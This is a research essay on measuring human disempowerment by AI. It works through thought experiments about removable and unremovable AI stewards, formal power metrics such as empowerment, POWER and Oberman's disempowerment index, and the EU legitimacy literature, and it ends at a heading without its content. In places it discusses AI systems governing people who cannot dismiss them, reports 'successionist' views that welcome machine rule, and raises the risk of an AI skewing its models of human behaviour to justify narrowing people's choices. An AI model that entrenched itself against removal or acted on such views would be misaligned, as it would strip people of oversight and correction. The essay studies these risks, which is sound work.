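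It is hard to tell whether people could reverse a decision when nobody has tried. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers cases with planted errors and recording whether they flag them. Overseers who approve everything are "rubber-stamping", and their formal power gives them little real influence. A commenter on the post replies that this test mainly catches failures that testers expect and can easily stage. It misses overseers who notice an error but stay silent for fear of legal liability, and institutions that respond too slowly after someone identifies a problem. The assembly could partly address this objection by holding a drill in which it cancels a minor decision, times the response and checks that its own staff can do the work.

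Real cases of reversing a handover to AI are also informative. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant, which it credited with the work of 700 customer service agents, and drastically slowed its hiring. Service then got worse in unusual cases, the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company committed to rehiring staff. Klarna could change course because it could still hire people who knew how to do the job. A society that had relied on an AI steward for fifty years might have a clear legal right to dismiss it but nobody able to replace it.

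### Prosperity without influence in theory and fiction

Kulveit and colleagues' concept of relative disempowerment already covers people who are well off but losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also considers people who have lost it permanently. It describes the state of the world by biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency, without combining them into one measure of severity. A large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered, and the survivors of a catastrophe that killed most people might still be able to recover.

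This analysis scores agency at a given time between 0 and 1, though only as a rough guide, because nobody has calibrated such a scale. It separately considers the probability that people avoid losing agency permanently once a dangerous process has begun. Agency can be low while that probability is high. Suppose a region appoints a steward for a fixed term of five years, and nobody can end the term early. People have little influence over public decisions during the term, but their chance of getting it back may be excellent. In a region whose steward can never be removed, both are low. An indicator that records only present influence would give the two regions the same score, so a designer who cares about permanence needs another pair of scenarios that differ only in whether people can recover the power they gave up.

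On this account, delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people can still change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. Showing that they have permanently lost this ability takes more evidence than showing that they have little influence today, because it requires explaining why nobody could restore it.

The best-known fictional treatment of an AI that governs well is the Culture, a civilisation in novels by Iain M. Banks. Its humans live for three and a half to four centuries, free from want, and vastly intelligent AI systems called Minds run the ships and many of the habitats. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that the starships do not need humans to run them, and that the humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". But he also gives the Culture a very direct democracy. Generally anyone may propose a ballot on any issue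 at any time, and every citizen has one vote. Machines usually carry out the result, and humans serve in rotation as liaison officers.

A comment on *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* asks whether the citizens of Iain M. Banks's Culture are empowered, or pets, or both, and answers that they have no actual power over the Minds. The New Atlantis' critical essay *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* likewise describes the Minds as governing the worlds where Culture citizens live. Life on a ship is close to the consulting steward scenario. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. On the large habitats, where referendums count for more, the citizens' power depends on whether the machine in charge would carry out a vote that it opposed, including a vote to replace it.

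In Banks's history of the Culture, ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight a great war. The losing minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. The votes changed what parts of the Culture did, which is some evidence of human influence. However, machines are citizens too, so a researcher would need to know how the humans voted and whether their votes could have changed the result. Average life satisfaction would not help, because it would probably be high on both the ships and the habitats.

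### Whether the steward's world is bad

People who agree on every fact about the unremovable steward can still disagree about whether its world is a bad one. Philosophers who take an instrumental view of self-government, such as Richard Arneson, hold that a say in collective decisions matters only for its results, so having no vote does not in itself wrong anyone. On this view, if the steward governed better than any arrangement in which people had a say, its world would be the better one. Its people would still be disempowered, but that would not show that anything had gone wrong.

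Others value self-government in itself, or at least think that being at someone's mercy is bad whatever the results. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow uses Pettit's idea of non-domination to argue that people would be unfree under even a friendly superintelligent AI, as a pet is under a kind owner, because it could still interfere in their choices whenever it liked. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. The comparison with God is hard for Sparrow's side to answer, because many religious people believe that God could interfere with anything they do and do not think their lives are worse for it.

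The two positions differ most clearly over people who do not mind lacking self-government. Banks remarks that people hate to feel useless, and the Culture's humans rely on its good works abroad to feel vicariously useful. An instrumentalist can accept this, since feeling useless lowers welfare. Someone who values self-government in itself has to say that the steward's subjects lack something important even if they feel useful and never miss having a vote, and has to say how much welfare it is worth. Many people who would prefer the removable to the unremovable steward at equal welfare would hesitate to give up the unremovable steward for poor self-government, where life satisfaction is 4 and the clinics have no medicine.

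A third group expects a good future without human control, or would plan for one. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that machines will make more and more corporate decisions until they run the world. It says this "will not be a bad thing" because the machines will follow the rules of capitalist society and cater to humans better than humans do, "at least for a while". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes "AI successionists", who are open to digital beings eventually replacing humanity, though some of them explicitly oppose human suffering. It also reports Sven Nyholm's argument that control over oneself is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. If a steward had interests of its own, the power to dismiss it at will might therefore wrong it, so the removable steward might not be better in every respect.

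Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a little evidence of what people would accept. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people about everyday and work tasks. They mostly wanted moderate to high levels of automation, but had less desire for AI to take the lead. On average, they trusted human workers (3.41) and teams of humans and AI (3.43) more than AI agents alone (3.02). About 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so they do not represent the public. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey that asked people the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. Acceptance of AI fell between the two waves.

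Neither survey asked about an AI government, and the word "optimal" combines human welfare and human influence, which the steward scenarios separate. A respondent might choose a human judge because she thinks humans judge better, or because she wants a human to be responsible even if the AI judges better. A survey could distinguish these reasons by describing the removable and unremovable stewards, with identical results, and asking respondents which they would prefer and how much income they would give up to live under it.

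### Why each side needs both measures

Even instrumentalists need to measure influence separately from welfare, because their position depends on a factual claim about which arrangements produce good results. That claim can't be tested with a measure that mixes influence with results.

There is reason to measure human influence even while welfare is high. Suppose an AI steward has a 1 per cent chance each year of going wrong, which would cut life satisfaction from 8 to 2. If people can remove the steward, they restore good government by the following year, and expected satisfaction each year is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 2, or 7.94. If they cannot remove it, the damage is permanent. The chance that the steward is still governing well in the fiftieth year is then 0.99 to the power of 50, about 0.605, and expected satisfaction that year is 0.605 × 8 + 0.395 × 2, or about 5.6. Yet the two societies would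 probably have the same satisfaction scores for most of the fifty years.

The instrumentalist can answer that people also make mistakes, and might dismiss a good steward and govern badly themselves. If that lowered welfare in the fiftieth year by more than about 2.3 points on average, the unremovable steward would do better that year, even with its 1 per cent risk. Finding out how often stewards fail and how badly people govern requires records of who could overrule whom, kept separately from records of people's welfare.

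Someone who values self-government in itself needs a measure of influence that does not rise with income. They also need a measure of welfare, to find out how much people lose by keeping self-government.

People who plan for a good future without human control have to show that the future would be good, and an index that combines welfare and influence could mislead them too. It might give the same middling score to a poor society that governs itself and a society with decent clinics and no votes. To judge their plan, they need a measure of welfare over time that excludes influence. They also need a separate record of whether people can still reverse the plan, because the good conditions may last only for a while.

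## Checking whether a formula for human power contains welfare

Researchers in information theory and AI have written formulas for how much power an agent has, mostly to study or steer the behaviour of machines. A designer could use one to measure people's influence. It is easy to miss when a formula includes welfare, because formulas look more exact than a count of reversed decisions. The steward scenarios are a good way to check for this.

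A small case is enough for this check. Suppose a region will adopt one of eight budgets next year, and the fifth is the best for residents by any standard of welfare. In the first version, residents choose the budget themselves. In the second, a steward always adopts the fifth budget, whatever anyone asks for. In the third, a steward adopts whichever budget residents request, but nothing prevents it from refusing later. To keep the arithmetic simple, we first treat the residents as one person.

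### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the link between an agent's actions and what happens afterwards as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a signal by choosing an action, and the later state of the world is what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the choice of action could carry into the later state. In bits, it is

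empowerment(*s*) = max over *p* of Σ *p*(*a*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × log₂ [P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) / P(*s′* | *s*)]

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is an action and *s′* is a state that may follow. P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that *s′* follows if the agent takes action *a*, and P(*s′* | *s*) is the same probability averaged over the agent's actions. The sum runs over all actions and all later states. *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and the formula uses the values of *p*(*a*) that make the sum largest.

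When residents choose the budget, the sum is largest if they pick each one with probability 1/8. Each budget then contributes 1/8 × log₂ 8, or 3/8, and the eight together add up to 3 bits. Under the fixed steward, the fifth budget has probability 1 whatever residents do, so the logarithm and their empowerment are both zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states the general rule that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. Under the obliging steward, a request works like a choice, so residents again have 3 bits of empowerment.

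The probabilities *p* serve only to find the maximum and do not predict what anyone will do, so empowerment measures the influence available to an agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add that the agent must be able to sense its control. On that view, residents who could never find out which budget the steward had adopted would have no empowerment.

The formula for empowerment has no symbol for how good a state is. The fixed steward's residents would score 0 bits whether the steward always adopted the best budget or always adopted the worst, so empowerment passes the steward test. But the formula also has no symbol for what people want, which causes other problems.

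Empowerment counts trivial options as much as important ones. If a steward let residents choose among 1,024 colours for the region's buses and decided everything else itself, they would have 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 3 bits if they could choose freely among eight budgets. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They show that an AI assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives the person broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might have, instead of one that lets them attain all of those goals.

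A designer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which parts of the world to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with what it calls a sensor, a matrix that selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A sensor for human influence could include taxes and hospital sites and leave out the colour of buses. It should also leave out private consumption, because a richer population can do more, and its empowerment would rise with income even if nobody gained a say in public decisions.

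Another problem is that empowerment doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions do. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do. That person is not particularly empowered, but the channel from the buttons to the universe has enormous capacity. Similarly, suppose a contrary steward adopts the second budget when residents ask for the first, the third when they ask for the second, and so on, adopting the first when they ask for the eighth. Requests still determine budgets exactly, so residents have 3 bits of empowerment even if they never work out the pattern and never get the budget they want.

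### POWER as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether highly capable machines would tend to gather power whatever their goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they represent a goal by a reward function *R*, which gives every state of the world a number. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

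POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward that the agent could collect from state *s* onwards if its goal were *R*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. To average over *R*, a researcher must supply a probability distribution over reward functions.

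Suppose the region permanently keeps whichever budget it adopts. POWER is then the average reward of the best available budget. If each budget's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 for one available option and 2/3 for two, as Turner and colleagues calculate. For *n* options it is *n*/(*n* + 1), so POWER is 8/9, or about 0.89, both for residents who choose among eight budgets and for residents with an obliging steward. Residents with a fixed steward have no influence, but their POWER is 0.5, while their empowerment is zero. The two measures still rank the cases in the same order.

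This result depends on the distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that a researcher can choose one under which a dead end, with no options, has the highest possible POWER. In their worked example, they prove that the state with more options has at least as much POWER under most distributions. That is reassuring for a theory about machines whose goals nobody knows yet. But someone measuring human influence would probably want a distribution of realistic goals rather than one picked at random, and the obvious way to find those goals is to ask people what they want.

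Suppose she surveys residents, finds that 90 per cent want the fifth budget, and gives each resident's preferred budget a reward of 1 and the others 0. Residents who choose freely have a POWER of 1. Under the fixed steward they have 0.9, because the only budget on offer is the one they want in nine cases out of ten. With equal weight on all eight budgets, residents under the fixed steward would have 1/8. The realistic distribution turns the measure into an estimate of the share of people who are satisfied, and if everyone wanted the fifth budget, the fixed steward would match self-government exactly.

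POWER also assumes that the agent pursues each goal perfectly, although an appendix relaxes this assumption. Like empowerment, it would give the highest score to a remote control with unlabelled buttons.

### The power to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to preserve and increase human power, so they need a formula that such a system could compute. They take the idea from Sen's capability approach. Their formula for one person has two steps, and the first asks how likely the person would be to attain a goal *g* if they pursued it:

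*C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if *g* already holds in state *s*; otherwise γ × the average of *C*(*s′*, *g*) over the next states *s′*

If the process ends without *g*, the capability *C* is 0. The probabilities in the average come from a model of what this person does when pursuing *g*, a model of what other people do, and the AI system's own policy, meaning how it acts in each state. The discount factor γ lowers the value of goals that take longer to reach. The second step combines capabilities for all the goals on a list into the person's individual power:

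*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals on the list. The reliability parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which makes reliable outcomes count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham recommend a value of 2.

Suppose ζ = 2, there is no discounting, and the list contains one goal for each of the eight budgets. If residents choose freely, they can attain each goal for certain, so every *C* is 1, the sum is 8 and their power is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Under the fixed steward, *C* is 1 for the fifth budget and 0 for the other seven, so the sum is 1 and residents' power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Under the obliging steward, residents would get any budget they asked for, so every *C* is again 1 and their power is 3 bits.

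All goals on the list count equally, so a steward that always adopted the worst budget would also leave residents with 0 bits. Their power would be lower if a lottery picked the budget. Each *C* would then be 1/8, the sum of their squares would be 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, and residents' power would be −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 so that someone at the mercy of chance ends up as far below zero as a free chooser is above it.

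Welfare can enter the formula through the list of goals. The designer can make goals as specific or as vague as she likes, and several can be achieved at once. Suppose she instead lists good health, safe streets, low unemployment, clean water, warm homes, good schools, reliable buses and short hospital queues, and the fifth budget achieves all eight. Every *C* is then 1 under the fixed steward, so residents who decide nothing have 3 bits. Residents who choose freely also have 3 bits, because they can pick the fifth budget. With this list, the same formula measures how well the region is doing.

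Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can distort the result, because some goals are much broader than others or come in many more variations. They suggest that one could instead make every possible state of the world a goal, but then an AI system that made lives longer would raise the score without giving anyone a choice. For example, someone whose life passes through eight successive states, one a year, with no choices, is certain to reach each of them. Without discounting, she has 3 bits of power, and sixteen such years would give her 4. Discounting shrinks this effect but does not remove it. A safer list would contain only alternatives that exclude one another, such as the eight budgets, because a steward could then satisfy at most one of them without being asked.

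The model of human behaviour matters as much as the list. Heitzig and Potham's formula handles unlabelled buttons better than empowerment does because it allows for people making mistakes. If residents press one of eight buttons without knowing which budget it brings, each *C* is 1/8 and their power is −3 bits, whereas their empowerment would be 3 bits. In Heitzig and Potham's example of an AI that decides how many options to offer, a person picks the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of options and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and eight budgets, this probability is about 0.51, and the power of residents who choose freely drops from 3 bits to about 1.1.

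A designer who assumes people are less competent will therefore report that they have less power, even when every institution is the same. With β = 2 she would also find that power peaks at around six options, so a steward that removed two budgets from the options would seem to empower residents slightly. This may be right when options really do overwhelm people. But if the steward supplies the model of how residents behave, it can justify narrowing their choices by assuming that they choose badly. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour.

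The different formulas can disagree even in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a link between individual power and empowerment: individual power sets a minimum, and empowerment a maximum, for goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. But in their simulations of random one-step environments, which excluded both of the failures they had identified in theory, the three measures agreed about which state was best only about as often as a coin flip would. A designer who switched from one formula to another could therefore reverse a ranking even with no steward involved.

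### What a person can guarantee

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. Oberman wants a measure that captures steering rather than luck and does not depend on a distribution over goals. He rejects POWER because it depends on such a distribution, and because a state that gives an agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER even though the agent steers nothing. He objects to empowerment because a loss measured in bits does not show what people can still achieve by their own standards. This limitation is partly an advantage for an indicator that has to exclude welfare.

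In Oberman's model, people act on the AI's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise do what they had planned. The fraction ε (epsilon) is their reliance. A person's guaranteed value is

*W*(*x*, ε) = max over π of min over σ of *V*(*x*, ε)

where *x* is the state of the world and *V* is the total value the person gets, by the standard of a goal *u*, with later rounds discounted. The plan π is what the person intends to do, regardless of what the advice says, and σ is the advisor's way of choosing its messages. So *W* is the most that the person can be sure of, however the advisor behaves. A person's power is the whole set of guaranteed values, one for each possible goal. Oberman describes the minimum as a normative commitment and connects it to Pettit's idea of non-domination.

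To get a single number, he takes the goal the person had at the start and compares what they could attain with no advisor at the start, *V*alone(*x*₀), with what they can now expect given the advisor's actual messages. This difference is the disempowerment index, and it splits into three parts:

index = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit

Displacement is how much less the person could attain alone in the present state *x*ₜ than in the starting state *x*₀. The lost guarantee, which Oberman calls the channel term, is *V*alone(*x*ₜ) − *W*(*x*ₜ, ε), or what the person could attain alone now minus what they can be sure of now. The benevolence credit is how much better the advisor treats them than the worst it could do.

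His smallest example has a single state. In each round a person does either a hard task that she values, worth 1, or an easy task worth 0. Without an advisor she always does the hard one. Suppose her reliance on the advisor is 0.8, so she follows her own plan in only 0.2 of rounds. If the advisor always recommended the easy task, she would get 0.2 per round. That is all she can be sure of, so she has lost a guarantee of 0.8. Now suppose the advisor actually always recommends the hard task. She gets 1 per round, 0.8 more than the worst case, so the benevolence credit is 0.8. Displacement is 0 because there is no other state to move to, and the index is 0 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

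| What the advisor recommends | Value per round | Lost guarantee | Benevolence credit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hard task | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The hard task three times in four | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always the easy task | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The lost guarantee depends only on her reliance, so it is the same in all three rows. The index ranges from 0 to 0.8 depending on how well the advisor treats her. It correctly measures how much worse off the advisor has made her, but as a measure of influence it is distorted by welfare. It shows no disempowerment in the first row, although in most rounds she could do nothing if the advisor changed its recommendation. Oberman makes the same point about this case, that the index nets out to zero even though she could not resist if the advisor stopped being kind.

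The index can also be negative, which counts as a gain in power. Suppose she succeeds at the hard task half the time on her own, for an average of 0.5 per round, but always succeeds with the advisor's directions. With a reliance of 0.8 and good advice, she gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, so the index is 0.5 − 0.9, or −0.4. Yet she could be sure of only 0.1 if the advisor stopped helping her.

Displacement has a similar weakness. If an unforeseen flood halved what someone could attain alone, displacement would rise even if that person had never followed any advice. A designer who applied the index to a real country would therefore record a natural disaster as disempowerment.

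The lost guarantee comes closest to measuring influence alone, but it still depends on how much the person had to lose. The woman who succeeds half the time loses a guarantee of 0.4, while the woman who always succeeds loses 0.8, although both rely on the advisor equally. Dividing each figure by what the person could attain alone gives 0.8 for both. Without this correction, a comparison between rich and poor countries would make the poorer ones seem to have lost less influence.

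### Why the formulas disagree about the obliging steward

To compare the formulas directly, we can treat a steward that makes the whole decision as an advisor residents rely on completely, so ε is 1. Suppose residents want the fifth budget, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0. POWER uses the even distribution of rewards, and individual power uses the list of eight budgets.

| | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power | Lost guarantee | Disempowerment index |
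|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents choose | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed steward | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
| Obliging steward | 3 bits | 0.89 | 3 bits | 1 | 0 |

The disempowerment index is zero in every row because residents always get the budget they want. The other columns all give the fixed steward a different value from self-government. They differ on the obliging steward, which scores the same as self-government on individual power and the same as the fixed steward on the lost guarantee.

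The formulas disagree because they treat the AI's behaviour differently. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI's policy helps determine the next state, so individual power is what residents can attain given how the steward actually behaves. Because the steward is obliging, they have 3 bits. Oberman takes the minimum over everything the advisor could do, so the possibility that the steward refuses counts even though it is obliging.

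This is the difference between effective power and non-domination. Residents would get whichever budget they wanted, and because they wanted it, which meets Sen's condition for effective power. But this power depends on the steward's favour, so they are not free from domination, like the subjects of Pettit's generous ruler. Neither formula measures control in Sen's sense, where people direct the procedure themselves. A region has 3 bits of individual power whether it has its own budget office or sends a single request to the obliging steward.

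Individual power is also stricter than effective power in one respect. A steward that guesses what residents want without consulting them could satisfy Sen's condition. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the AI's policy depends on the state of the world and not directly on anybody's goal, so a person's goal affects the outcome only through what that person does from now on. A steward that relied entirely on surveys from past years would do the same thing whatever residents wanted now, so they would have 0 bits of individual power. If it acted on new survey answers, answering would count as a way of choosing.

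In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest building in a small chance that the AI breaks down or becomes corrupted, to discourage it from making people depend on it. Suppose the obliging steward has a 10 per cent chance of ignoring a request and adopting none of the eight budgets. Each *C* is then 0.9, the sum is 8 × 0.81, or 6.48, and residents have about 2.7 bits. The lower score reflects the steward's unreliability but not the residents' dependence on it. If an engineer proved that the steward would never refuse, the score would return to 3 bits, but on Pettit's view residents would still be living under a master who happened to be kind.

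A designer can avoid settling this argument by running the same formula twice, once with the AI's actual behaviour and once with the most obstructive behaviour available to it. The sums are easiest to compare before taking the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham interpret these sums as an effective number of attainable goals. Under the fixed steward, the sums are 1 for actual behaviour and 0 for the most obstructive. Under the obliging steward they are 8 and 0, because residents would attain nothing they asked for if it refused every request. Under a steward that residents can overrule at once, both sums are 8. The sum for actual behaviour measures effective power, and the difference between the two sums measures how much of that power depends on the AI's cooperation.

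The worst case can also be too harsh. Oberman's ε measures how often people follow advice, not whether they could stop. An assembly that accepted every decision of a removable steward would have a reliance and a lost guarantee of 1, the same as a population that could not remove its steward. People in his model form their own plans without using what the advice says, so nobody notices bad advice and changes course. Oberman acknowledges this restriction and shows that his limits overstate the loss for someone who does read the advice.

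It would be fairer to take the worst case only over what the steward could do before people stopped it. Suppose an assembly can dismiss its steward at three months' notice and would notice a betrayal immediately. Over ten years, the steward could then withhold what residents want for at most three of the 120 months, so the lost guarantee would be 0.025. A steward that nobody can remove could withhold it for all ten years. Limiting the worst case in this way fits Pettit's idea of virtual control.

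### From one person to a society

Applying any of these formulas to a real region means dropping the assumption that residents are one person, and the result reverses if power is then measured for each individual. Heitzig and Potham compute each person's capability by averaging over the goals that other people might have. Among a million voters, one vote almost never changes the outcome, so each resident has about a 1/8 chance of getting any particular budget, however she votes. Her individual power is then about −3 bits, the same as under a lottery, compared with 0 bits under the fixed steward. A designer who scored residents one at a time would conclude that people have more power under a steward that ignores them than in a democracy.

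The reliability parameter ζ produces this ranking because it treats an unpredictable result as worse than a predictable one, even when the individual affects neither. Setting ζ to 1 would give both regions about 0 bits, which is still wrong. Heitzig and Potham's method of combining individual scores does not correct this, since every voter has the same low score. For a society, the measure to use is one they mention in a footnote, which defines a group's collective power by what its members could attain together. All voters acting together, or any 500,001 of them, can secure any of the eight budgets, so they have 3 bits. Under the fixed steward, no group has more than 0 bits.

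Someone would still have to estimate the probabilities, which may be the hardest part because each of these formulas depends on what would happen if people acted differently from how they did. Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI has a model of the world that supplies these probabilities, and do not cover how to train it. They test their ideas on stylised cases with one or two people and plan to develop methods for larger settings later.

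Computing empowerment is slow even with a good model. *Efficient Empowerment* reported in 2015 that the standard algorithm took too much computation to run in real time on a robot. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* simplifies the problem by treating the link from actions to outcomes as linear, so that twice the action has twice the effect. Elections aren't linear, because two more votes can turn a loss with 499,999 votes out of a million into a win.

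Oberman's quantities look easier to collect, because an office can count how often its staff follow a system's recommendations. But he concedes that a single number for reliance is a caricature, since people trust advice on some subjects and not others. His baseline, what people would do without the advisor, can in principle be observed when the system first arrives. After that, people lose skills they no longer use. A comparison with their original abilities then leaves out part of what has changed, while a comparison with their present abilities would make the loss seem very small. For a whole society, perhaps no one ever recorded the baseline.

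Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the most practical proposal so far. They derive a minimum for goal revelation from two rates in a deployed system's logs, which are how often people get what they were trying to get and how often they would have got it by chance. Suppose applicants to a benefits office can ask for any of eight kinds of support, the office grants the kind requested 80 per cent of the time, and chance alone would produce a match 12.5 per cent of the time. The standard formula for the divergence between these rates gives a minimum of about 1.7 bits, out of a possible 3. An office could track this figure every month.

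The logs include only what people asked for, though, and applicants who expect a refusal may stop asking. If the remaining applicants asked only for what the system was already inclined to give, the match rate would rise while influence fell. An obliging steward would also have a perfect match rate until it first refused a request.

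## Sorting candidate indicators by where they sit in a decision

Few public bodies could supply the probabilities that these formulas need. Most indicators that researchers have proposed are simpler statistics, such as AI's share of national output or the share of decisions that staff override. Designers need a quick way to tell which of these have anything to do with influence. A vocabulary that political scientists developed while debating whether the European Union is democratic helps with this.

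### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that people comply with policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily get away with disobeying, because they think the government is legitimate. In modern Western countries, that belief rests on two kinds of argument. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that the governing process responds to the preferences people express. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that policies solve the problems people share.

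Scharpf traces the input argument to Rousseau and the French Revolution, and the output argument to Aristotle, Montesquieu and the Federalist Papers. Proponents of the output argument fear tyrannical majorities as well as self-serving rulers, so they favour independent courts, central banks and regulators that majorities cannot easily interfere with. On this view a government can gain legitimacy by taking some decisions out of voters' hands. In later work Scharpf relates the two arguments to an older contrast between governments as "agents" and as "trustees" of the people. In these terms, the unremovable steward is a trustee.

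Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argues that this scheme leaves out how a government turns demands into policies. She calls the quality of that process throughput legitimacy and describes it as governing with the people. It covers how well the process works, whether officials answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see it, and how open it is to organised groups that want to be consulted.

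The European Union is the original case because it spreads the three across different levels of government. According to Schmidt, output and throughput come mainly from the Union's own institutions, while input comes mainly from national politics. For decades hardly anyone minded. Scharpf argues that this was because European policy mostly removed trade barriers and set product standards, which member governments broadly supported and few voters cared about. Legitimacy became an issue once the Union's agenda included matters such as the environment, security and employment. This is a reason not to treat public calm as a sign of influence when building an indicator, since people may leave an institution alone because it has not yet decided anything that matters to them.

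Measures of input and throughput are mostly procedural indicators, which cover who decides, how they decide, and whether anyone can contest or reverse the decision. Measures of output are outcome indicators, which cover results. But some of what Schmidt includes in throughput belongs with results. An agency that issues permits in two days instead of two months serves applicants better without giving them any more say. A steward that nobody could remove could still do very well on most of her throughput criteria, since it could work efficiently, publish its reasons and hear every interest group. It would fail only on accountability, because nobody could hold it responsible. So a good process is not enough to show that people have influence.

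### Can people tell the three apart?

Survey researchers write separate questions for each kind of legitimacy. Haesevoets, Roets and colleagues (2024), for example, built a scale with two questions each on input, throughput and output, and tested it on 4,583 politicians, civil servants, members of civil society and citizens. It is harder to tell whether the answers change independently of one another when the decision process changes.

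Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested this in an experiment with 572 people. Everyone read a short text about how the EU divides its annual budget, with the same pie chart of the result. Only the last paragraph differed. Some people read that EU politicians had made the decisions, some that an AI system had made them alone, and the rest that politicians had passed decisions suggested by AI. They then rated the process and the result on scales from 1 to 5. For input, they judged, for example, whether people like them could influence the process. For throughput, they judged whether it was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they judged whether it would achieve goals such as better transport links, and whether they accepted the decision.

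| Compared with politicians deciding alone | AI decides alone | Politicians pass AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |
| Achieving the goals | 0.22 lower | No significant difference |
| Accepting the decision | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |

The right-hand column is the best evidence that the three can change separately. People thought they had less say when politicians worked from AI suggestions, but they found the process about as fair and the results about as good. A single score for legitimacy would have understated or hidden that drop.

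The results for AI deciding alone are less encouraging. People expected less from the same budget when AI had drawn it up, so their opinion of the process affected their opinion of the results. The wording may have contributed, since one question asked whether the process was satisfactory and another whether the decision satisfied them. One of the input questions also worked differently across the three groups, which Starke and Lünich had to allow for in their model. The same could happen in a survey that compares answers from before and after a government adopts AI. The average input score for politicians was only 1.90, which left little room for a fall.

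### Whether one can stand in for another

Scharpf holds that strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness in another, although democracies weigh them differently. Schmidt thinks that good policy can partly offset weak participation, and the reverse. She doubts that a good process, which she calls throughput, can make up for bad policy or minimal participation, but thinks a corrupt or biased process discredits both. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she still describes throughput as indispensable but no substitute for policy or participation.

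Experiments suggest that results matter most to the public. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to choose between ways of governing with randomly varied features. Output mattered most to their choices, but input and throughput also mattered, largely regardless of how good the output was. Input mattered somewhat more when the body had a lot of formal authority. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found that people accepted a decision much more readily if it went their way. Werner and Snagovsky, in *Do voters support democracy at all costs?*, report that voters in Australia and the United Kingdom value democratic norms but will give some up for a leader whose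 policies they agree with.

All of these studies measure what people will accept, though, whereas influence is about what they can change. If good results make people more accepting, acceptance is likely to stay high in a prosperous society even as its people lose influence. A designer can borrow the three positions from this literature, but an overall legitimacy score would mix welfare back into the measure of influence.

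### Four questions

A designer can sort a candidate indicator by asking four questions about it.

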